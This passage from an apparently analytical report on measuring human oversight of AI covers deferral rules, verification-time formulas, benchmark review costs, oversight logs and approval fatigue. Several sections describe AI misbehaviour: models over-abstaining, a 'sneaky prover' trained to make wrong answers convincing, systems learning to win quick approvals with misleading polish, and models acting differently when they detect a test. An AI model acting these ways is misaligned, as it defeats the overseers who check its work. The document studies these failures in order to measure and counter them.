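A system can also abstain too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests whether models can answer from supplied documents, found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues rarely saw excessive abstention, so it probably depends on the task. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which shows whether a model answers too often or abstains too often.

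Several of the measures above, when used alone, reward a model for abstaining too often. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. A program that never answered would be useless, yet its rate would be zero. It would also have beaten all four models in the 2026 SimpleQA experiment at penalties of 3 and 9, where abstaining was better than giving their answers because they all scored below zero without the safeguard.

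Training can push a model into the same behaviour. When researchers removed one part of the training reward in *Omni-Persona* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, the model largely stopped attempting answers and its calibrated accuracy rose. Changing the sizes of the rewards and penalties did not remove the trade-off between finding answers and abstaining when there were none.

Requiring a minimum coverage stops a system from winning by never answering. Publishing results at several thresholds stops developers from choosing the one that makes their model look best, as model A's developer could by picking any threshold under 32.5%. If the threshold changes unpredictably from question to question, developers also cannot tune a model to a single value. Vague answers are harder to score. A model that replies "sometime in autumn" when asked for a date might get credit for being right or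 for abstaining, depending on the grader. AbstentionBench's automatic grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may come from the grading.

A fully autonomous system can still get full marks under penalised scoring if it is always right. Every abstention also gets the same score, whether the case then goes to a specialist or to nobody.

### Deferring to a particular person

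Deferral scores account for who receives the case. Suppose a hospital's AI system hands over every case on which it is less than 75% confident. In one case, it has a 60% chance of being right, but the only person available is a trainee with a 45% chance. In another, the system has an 85% chance, and a specialist with a 95% chance is available. The system hands the first case to the trainee and keeps the second, and both decisions lower the expected number of right answers.

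Learning to defer replaces the threshold with a comparison:

defer if P(person right on this case) − P(AI right on this case) > c

where c is the cost of the person's time, in the same units as the value of a right answer. David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the approach in 2018, and in 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train the AI and the deferral rule together so that, with enough data, they approach the best possible rule. If the person has time for only 50 cases a day, the system should pass on the 50 where the difference is greatest, which may not be the 50 on which it is least confident.

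The evaluator scores the final decisions, whoever made them, and compares the result with the scores of the AI alone and the person alone. The method needs records of how that person, or similar people, did on similar cases. Those records go out of date as people learn or leave, so a system that scored well with last year's staff may not score well with this year's.

### Help on the cases the AI is unsure about

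In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared threshold and comparison rules on 1,586 questions covering areas including general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people recruited online took part. On the main test set, the AI alone scored 68.9%, and a majority vote of three people scored 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 points above the AI alone, but the study was far too small to confirm that gain.

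There was little to gain, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, although people often caught what the AI missed on those tasks.

The researchers then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 of these questions that they used for testing, the results were:

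| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% |
| AI alone | 37.7% |
| People who saw the AI's two best answers | 38.3% |

Uplift was 9.9 points. Synergy was 0.6 points, or less than one question out of 122. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the uplift therefore came from questions the AI already had right. People also tended to stick with the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

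A system that always chose the better of the AI's answer and the unaided majority's would have scored 53.3% on these questions. Choosing well between the two could therefore have raised scores far more than this kind of help did. The participants were not experts, however, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

### When people get only the hard cases

Questions that were hard for the AI were hard for people too. Individual participants scored 43.5% on the full test set but 28.4% on the low-confidence questions. A designer who estimates P(person right) from people's average accuracy will therefore build a system that defers too often. The estimate has to come from cases like those the person will receive.

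Deferring the hardest cases to a person can make the person look worse than the AI. Suppose an AI system answers 900 cases with 95% accuracy and passes the 100 hardest to a person, who gets 60% of them right. A manager who compares 95% with 60% may decide to remove the person, even though the AI might have gotten only 40% of those cases right. To prevent this mistake, the evaluator should record the answer the AI would have given on every case it defers.

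The person never sees the 45 errors among the 900 cases that the system answered. Someone who sees only difficult cases may also forget what an ordinary one looks like. Sending them a random sample of the answered cases would help with both problems. A sample of 100 would contain about five of the errors, enough for a rough check on the system's claimed accuracy, but it would double the number of cases the person has to review.

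## Measuring how much work it takes to check an output

How much work it takes to review 100 extra cases depends on whether each takes a minute or an hour. That time depends partly on the AI system. A spreadsheet that links every total to the invoices behind it is quicker to check than one with bare totals, even if both are equally accurate. Most benchmarks don't measure this checking time.

### Expected human time per task

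An evaluator can include verification cost by calculating the expected human time per task:

E = v + (1 − p) × r

Here v is the time it takes to check the output, p is the chance that the output is right, and r is the time it takes to redo the work if the output is wrong. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to do a task and another 60 to redo it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the output is right | 80% | 90% |
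| Checking time | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Expected time spent redoing the work | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Expected human time | 27 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Time saved | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |

System A is less accurate than System B but saves more than twice as much time, because B's output takes 25 minutes longer to check and its extra accuracy saves only six minutes of redoing work.

A system saves time only if v is less than p × r. At 80% accuracy, a 60-minute task is worth giving to the system if checking takes under 48 minutes. The evaluator should add the time spent writing the request to v, and use a smaller r if people can repair a wrong output instead of starting again.

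### When the checker misses errors

The formula assumes that checking catches every error and never rejects good work. Without that assumption, it becomes

E = v + [(1 − p) × d + p × f] × r + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

where d is the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches, f is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects by mistake, and L is the loss from an error that gets through, expressed in minutes of work.

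Suppose checkers catch 70% of A's errors and 90% of B's, and never reject good work. A then takes 23.4 minutes and B takes 45.4. Both figures are lower than before because people don't redo work when they miss its errors, so careless checking looks better in a study that records only the minutes spent. If each missed error loses L minutes, the totals become 23.4 + 0.06L for A and 45.4 + 0.01L for B. B is the better choice when L is more than 440 minutes, or a little over seven hours.

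The same formula shows when checking is worthwhile. Checking system A's output saves time only if a missed error would lose the user more than about 167 minutes. If A's accuracy rose to 99% and its output were no easier to check, the threshold would rise to about 37 hours, and many users would reasonably stop checking. If a check took one minute instead of 15 at that accuracy, the threshold would be about three and a half hours. Making outputs easier to check is therefore one way to keep people involved as systems become more accurate.

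An evaluator can measure v, d and f by giving checkers an unlabelled mix of right and wrong outputs and timing their checks. The wrong outputs should be the system's own mistakes, because errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot. The share of wrong outputs should match normal use, because people check less carefully when errors are rare.

### Review costs in GDPval and cost-of-pass

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers realistic office work, comes with a calculation much like the simple formula. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. The researchers then estimated how long a task would take an expert who tries the model once and does the work alone if the result is not good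 enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's running time, R is the review time, w is the share of comparisons that the model won, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes. The table shows how many times faster the expert would be with each model.

| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review and rework | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
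|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to 12%, so the work takes about 360 minutes instead of 404. GPT-4o would slow the expert down because it wins less than about 27% of comparisons (109/404), the rate at which a model saves as much time as it takes to review its output.

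These models are more than a year old, and current ones would do better. But review time limits how much time any model can save. A model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster if each result still took 109 minutes to review. For GPT-5, halving the review time would save as much time as raising the win rate by 13 percentage points. However, the published figures are consistent with a single average review time for all four models, so making a model's work easier to check would not improve its result in this calculation.

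The calculation underestimates the time the models save in one respect, because it assumes that the expert redoes every task where the model's output loses to the human version. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the tasks with those verdicts, they would be about 2.2 times faster with GPT-5.

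The calculation is too generous in another respect, because it leaves out the harm from missed errors. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so review is far from perfect. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its work, were catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If reviewers missed all of these, an average of about 47 hours' work lost per mistake would cancel the time saved by trying GPT-5 once.

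In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use a simpler measure, the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. This is the expected cost of trying until an attempt succeeds, but someone has to check whether each attempt succeeded. Erol and colleagues leave the cost of checking out of their main results, though they explain how to add it to the cost of each attempt.

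In GDPval, running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, so with a win rate of 39% its cost-of-pass would be about $2. Expert review cost an average of $86. Adding that to each attempt raises the cost-of-pass to about $222, compared with $361 for an expert working alone.

Leaving out checking also makes guessing look efficient. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, pick random answers on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its cost-of-pass was about a fiftieth of a cent, compared with $8.07 for the best of the ten real models. The $8.07 includes paying a human expert for questions where that is cheaper. With four options per question, a guesser needs four attempts on average, so if each check cost $5, a right answer would cost $20. Erol and colleagues also suggest shuffling the options and requiring the same answer each time.

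As METR points out, neither calculation measures real collaboration within a task. In GDPval's formula, the person either accepts the model's work or redoes the whole task, and cost-of-pass assigns each task to the person or the model, whichever is cheaper.

### Would a reviewer accept the work?

Checking code with automatic tests takes much less work than expert review. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its patch, or set of code changes, passes the tests. METR (2026) examined how often the projects' maintainers would accept patches that pass. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

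The maintainers' judgments were not entirely consistent. METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when METR judged success by the tests and about 8 minutes when it used the maintainers' decisions.

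Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so a rejected patch often needs a small repair rather than a complete redo.

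Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI explains that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but that sample was small and not random.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to apply the maintainer's standard in a benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score. Some criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the original version passed bad patches 81% less often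 than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

The new version is much harder for most models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. Current models also fall short of a reviewer's standard in other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

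These tests measure whether a reviewer would accept the work, but not how long the review takes. A maintainer might need ten minutes to approve one patch and a day to approve another. FrontierCode also favours autonomous systems by design. Cognition wants agents to work out what users mean and finish "without repeated corrections or clarifications". A benchmark that favoured assistance could time maintainers as they review the patches. METR had its maintainers record their review time and how long they would need to write the patch themselves, two of the quantities in the formula.

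### Correct proofs and understood proofs

In mathematics, AI has produced work faster than people can check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* That is a low error rate, but it includes only errors found within a day.

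Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems. It therefore made progress on about one problem for every ten on which it did not. If mathematicians had received all the attempts unsorted, they would have spent most of their checking time on failures.

The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program with a small core that verifies that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem. Lean would reject a sign error in a step of the proof, but it could not detect one in the statement if the mistaken version were also provable.

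That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts without such a proof. If each took a specialist ten hours to check, the whole set would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. But machine-checkable proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles's 1995 paper on the theorem is more than 100 pages long.

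A machine-checked proof is correct even if nobody understands it. A mathematician who understands a proof can explain why the theorem is true, say which step would fail if an assumption were dropped, and use the idea on another problem. This problem is much older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through far more cases than a person could comfortably check. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied because the proof gave them little insight into why four colours suffice.

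STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, as evidence that they understand it. The 2027 programme committee introduced this rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to its *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

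The video adds work to each submission, and a clear explanation may also help reviewers. But the video is weak evidence that the author understands the paper, because the author could read a script that an AI wrote. Answers to live questions about changed assumptions or related problems would be harder to fake, but asking those questions would take more of the reviewers' time.

An evaluator could measure understanding separately from correctness. One group of specialists would read an AI system's proofs, and another would read human proofs of similar theorems. Both groups would then answer questions that test their understanding, without using AI. The metric would be the reading time each group needed to reach a set score. A system that produced correct but incomprehensible proofs would do badly, even if the proof checker Lean could verify them in seconds.

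### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train models to give answers that are easier to check. In 2021 Cem Anil and others proposed prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to give answers that another can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

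A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to judge whether they are correct. In some runs the prover is "helpful" and earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in others it is "sneaky" and earns reward for wrong ones that do. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats. As the verifier becomes harder to fool, the helpful prover has to write solutions whose steps the verifier can follow.

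The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than that model, a loss of accuracy the researchers called a "legibility tax".

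By the formula, a loss of accuracy is worthwhile if the time saved on checking exceeds the time lost to extra mistakes. On a 60-minute task, a five-point drop in accuracy loses three minutes. However, the experiment covered only easy problems with known answers, and training a verifier is harder when nobody knows the right answer.

Later work tackled harder cases. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which is meant to stop a dishonest model from hiding an error among so many small claims that nobody can find it. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model from the same year, learned to write proofs using a verifier that checks the whole argument for faults, and was also rewarded for assessing its own proofs honestly. For everyday assistants, Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 training method by Wu and others that penalises a model for making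 users read and write too much.

### Outputs that only look easy to check

The sneaky prover shows how a developer could game a measure of checking time. As its training went on, people became worse at judging its solutions. A commercial system could have a similar effect without any intention to deceive if its developer rewarded it for quick approvals. It might learn to add a confident summary, tidy formatting or a list of tests that do not cover the difficult parts. (Persuasive answers can win votes in preference rankings for the same reason.)

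Suppose system A's developer adds a summary that cuts checking time from 15 minutes to 5, but checkers now catch only 20% of errors instead of 70%. If each missed error adds a loss equal to 300 minutes, the expected total rises from 41.4 minutes to 55.4. A metric that left out this loss would make the summary look like a great improvement, because expected human time alone falls from 23.4 minutes to 7.4.

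Evaluators should report checking time together with the share of errors caught, using outputs whose faults they already know. They can also add a condition in which the system is told to produce convincing wrong answers. If checkers approve those as readily as right ones, a short checking time is weak evidence that the outputs are easy to check. Neither test is fully reliable, because a model that detects the test may behave differently in use.

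### Cheap checks also train autonomous systems

Another objection is that tasks with quick checks are the easiest to train AI to do alone. In reinforcement learning from automatically checked rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This depends on quick checking. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, a million attempts would take about 1.8 million hours of expert time, while a program could check each attempt in seconds for many kinds of code or formal proof.

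A better verifier can therefore lead to a more autonomous system. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier made proofs easier to check, and it also supplied the reward used to train the model to write them. Standards based on human review may have the same effect. Once maintainers have turned their judgment into criteria that software can apply, a developer can use those criteria to train models as well as test them.

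SWE-2's scores suggest that agents can learn to meet a maintainer's standard. Cognition made this coding model by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2. The gain carried over to version 2.0's harder tasks and stricter criteria, so it probably did not come only from tuning to the older benchmark.

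This objection is largely right about tasks that a program can check. A fully autonomous system whose output is checked by a program would need almost no human time, which is the best possible score on the formula. The objection is weaker for tasks judged by what a particular person wants, such as writing a speech that sounds like the speaker, because no program can fully check that.

An evaluator who wants people to stay in charge should therefore measure how well they understand the output as well as how long they take to check it. For code, maintainers could approve a patch and then, a week later, try to fix a new bug in it without AI. This test is slow and expensive, so it is a poor source of rewards for training at scale. A developer could instead train a model against a simulated maintainer, as in a prover-verifier game, which would give the model a reason to write code that people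 can follow.

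## Counting the human oversight that deployed systems need

Users of an AI agent have to check its finished work. While it is running, they also approve its actions, answer its questions and stop it when it goes wrong. Oversight load counts this attention. Developers already have much of the data because their products log every message and approval, so they can study millions of real tasks without recruiting participants. But every count is incomplete, partly because logs don't record what the user was looking at or thinking about.

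| What the log can count | What the count misses |
|---|---|
| Approvals | Whether the user read the action before allowing it |
| Interruptions | Why the user stopped the agent, and the times they should have stopped it but didn't |
| Corrections | Mistakes the user fixed by hand or never noticed |
| Clarifying questions from the agent | Whether the questions were necessary, and what the agent guessed instead of asking |
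| Minutes between a request and the user's reply | Whether the user was thinking about the request or eating lunch |
| Time the agent runs between human inputs | How hard the work was, and whether anyone was watching |

Approvals are more informative when the evaluator also knows which actions were wrong. Lee proposes measuring the "reliance slope", or how strongly people's acceptance depends on whether the AI is right. Someone who approves 98% of good actions and 97% of bad ones is barely supervising, even though the log is full of approvals. Lee would also record the timing of overrides, since stopping an agent before it deletes a file is more useful than objecting afterwards.

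Minutes of attention are the hardest to measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. An agent can wait an hour for a ten-second reply, so people did not necessarily spend all that time supervising.

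Employees cannot read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the company's estimates of how many hours one person would need to read a week's output from their own agents: 12 in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report an emergency, so the number of requests is a poor guide to how much attention each one deserves.

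### How people supervise Claude Code

The most detailed public data on oversight come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper covers sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, all from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the transcripts because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

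Half of Claude Code's runs lasted less than about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product contributed to it. Run length is a poor measure of progress because a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

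Users supervised differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is everything the agent does between one human message and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

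The rise in interruptions may partly reflect longer turns, which give users more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about five actions for novices at the task and 12 for experts. If turns lengthened by the same amount as people got used to Claude Code, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. This is only an illustration, because the two studies define experience differently, but it shows that the trend can reverse when evaluators count interruptions per action instead of per turn.

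Users also interrupt for different reasons. In 32% of cases they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. Claude Code stopped by itself most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), but 12% of its stops were requests for passwords or other access, which better setup might have avoided. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

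Among customer-built agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, it could not detect any review after the agent had finished.

The later study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, measured who directed the work. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This measure is closer to the definition of an assistive system than run length is, though a simple percentage weights trivial and crucial decisions equally.

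There is less evidence about other developers' products. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which used data from the code editor Cursor and found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. That matches the rise in automatic approval. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage records with productivity signals from GitHub, where programmers store and review code. But its usage records also come from Claude Code, so it provides an outside view of the same product, not a comparison with a rival.

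### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts whole conversations into automation and augmentation. Claude makes the classification by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts. There are five patterns:

| Label | Pattern | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document |
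| Automation | Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then reports back or asks for changes |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for knowledge or an explanation |

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations in its chat product. The Business Engineer puts the split at 53% augmentation and 44% automation. But among companies that connect Claude to their own software, Anthropic classified 77% of use as automation in September 2025.

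The labels are at best a rough guide to oversight. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This counts as automation, although the user is directing the revisions. The classifier also has no information about what happens after the conversation. According to HR Dive, Anthropic acknowledges that a memo written entirely by Claude counts as automation even if the user then rewrites it.

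The June report also rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but one human prompt in Claude Code. In conversations using the mid-sized Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so model choice does not explain the whole gap.

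A developer could therefore improve its augmentation share by reporting only on chat. In March, Anthropic (2026) noted that coding was moving from collaborative chats to automated use through customers' software. As such work leaves chat, the chat figures become less representative of how people use Claude overall.

### Should the number of interventions go up or down?

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session in Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together these figures suggest that the agent improved. The drop in interventions alone would not suggest this, because interventions also fall when people get tired of checking or when an agent guesses instead of asking.

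If fewer interventions counted as progress, a system that nobody could interrupt would get the best possible score. Rewarding more interventions would let a developer score well with an agent that asked permission to open every file, or one that made many mistakes for users to correct. A target in between would not help much, since renaming a folder and moving a company's payroll to new software need very different amounts of oversight.

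### What happened to self-driving disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves, how often the self-driving mode was disengaged, and why. Journalists and companies turned these reports into rankings by miles per disengagement, in which higher was better.

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safety required it. Companies had to judge what safety required. Google replayed takeovers in a simulator to help decide which ones to report. Apple counted almost every takeover until mid-2018, then only those it considered important. Its report for that year averaged about one disengagement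 per mile. Unlike the Assembly's overview, the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

The rate also depended on where a company drove. In the 2019 reports Baidu came first with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with about 13,000, but Baidu had driven only 108,000 miles and Waymo 1.45 million. In 2020 Kyle Vogt of the self-driving company Cruise called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. The criticism was sound, although companies had an interest in dismissing a number that could embarrass them. A company's rate looked worse if a cautious test driver took over early, and better if a driver failed to take over when necessary.

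It also stopped covering cars once they entered commercial service, because only companies with testing permits had to report disengagements. A bill described by LegiPlex would have extended the reporting requirement to cars in service, but it did not become law. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo was by then carrying passengers for millions of miles, and the department often learned from social media and the news that cars had stopped in traffic.

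In April 2026 the state dropped disengagement reports because, the department explains, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the car from driving reliably. Companies also have to report:

- how long a driverless car blocked a traffic lane before a person moved it, and whether it obstructed emergency services
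- hard braking by test cars on faster roads, with the location and what triggered it
- total miles driven

Apart from the braking data, these duties apply to cars in service as well as those in testing.

The new rules are better because they require a record of what went wrong and its consequences. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to log the cause of each intervention and how long the agent was stuck. But a narrower definition can hide problems. If a car's software confidently chooses a dangerous path and the driver takes over, a company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The developer of an agent that confidently deleted the wrong files could argue the same.

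### Errors caught for the attention spent

An evaluator can measure what interventions achieve instead of counting them. Suppose two systems each make an error on 10 of 100 tasks. System A requests the user's attention twice per task, and its users catch 90% of the errors. System B requests it once every two tasks, and its users catch 40%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for attention | 200 | 50 |
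| Errors caught | 9 | 4 |
| Errors let through | 1 | 6 |
| Errors caught per 100 requests | 4.5 | 8 |

B catches more errors per request but lets through six times as many errors. Ranking systems by this ratio would favour B, even where a single missed error could ruin a business. A developer could raise the ratio further by having the system ask only about the most obvious mistakes, or by adding easy mistakes for users to find.

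A better score adds a cost for missed errors, like the formula for checking finished work:

total cost = minutes of attention + errors let through × L

As before, L is the loss from one missed error, in minutes. If each request takes a minute, the total is 200 + L minutes for A and 50 + 6L for B, so A is better when L is more than 30. If supervisors' time is fixed, the evaluator could instead give both systems the same number of minutes of supervision and compare how many errors get through.

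Errors that nobody noticed do not appear in the usage log, so the evaluator has to check a random sample of finished tasks, including ones on which the agent never asked for help. Checking 50 of system B's 100 tasks would find only about three of its six missed errors.

An autonomous system can still win on this score. If it made one error in 100 tasks and never asked for attention, its total penalty would be only L, which is less than A. An evaluator who wants people to remain able to stop the system also needs to test whether those people would notice when something went wrong.

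### Approval fatigue and falling attention

System A's advantage depends on people reading 200 requests carefully. If they grew tired and caught only half of the errors, A's total would be 200 + 5L minutes, and it would beat B only when the time lost to a missed error exceeded 150 minutes, rather than 30. The software developer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, which requires fewer approvals, though he notes that it would have failed to stop the action in 11% of the cases he discusses.

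Automation bias raises a similar concern. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) reviews studies in which people gave automated recommendations too much weight and checked less for themselves, particularly when the work was demanding or the stakes were high. Having a person in the approval chain can therefore make a system look better supervised than it is.

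People can become much worse at catching errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and others asked people to search for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. The task was simpler than supervising an agent, but the result suggests that people will catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it becomes more reliable. Evaluators should therefore measure that share again for each new version.

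When real errors are too rare to measure the catch rate, the evaluator can plant some. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. For an AI agent, the evaluator could occasionally replay one of the agent's past mistakes in a copy of the user's files, where it can do no damage, and record whether and how quickly the user stops it. The planted errors have to stay rare and unpredictable, or users will look for tests instead of checking the work as they normally would.

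A supervisor can also be attentive but no longer know enough to recognise a mistake. Di Santi and Florida propose testing people periodically without AI and calculating

drift = (later score − earlier score) / time between tests

so a programmer whose unaided score falls from 70 to 64 over six months has a drift of −1 point a month. They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation. In a real workplace the tests would take time away from other work, and employees might resist them if managers could use the scores to decide whom to dismiss.

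## Using people's votes to rank models, and how developers game them

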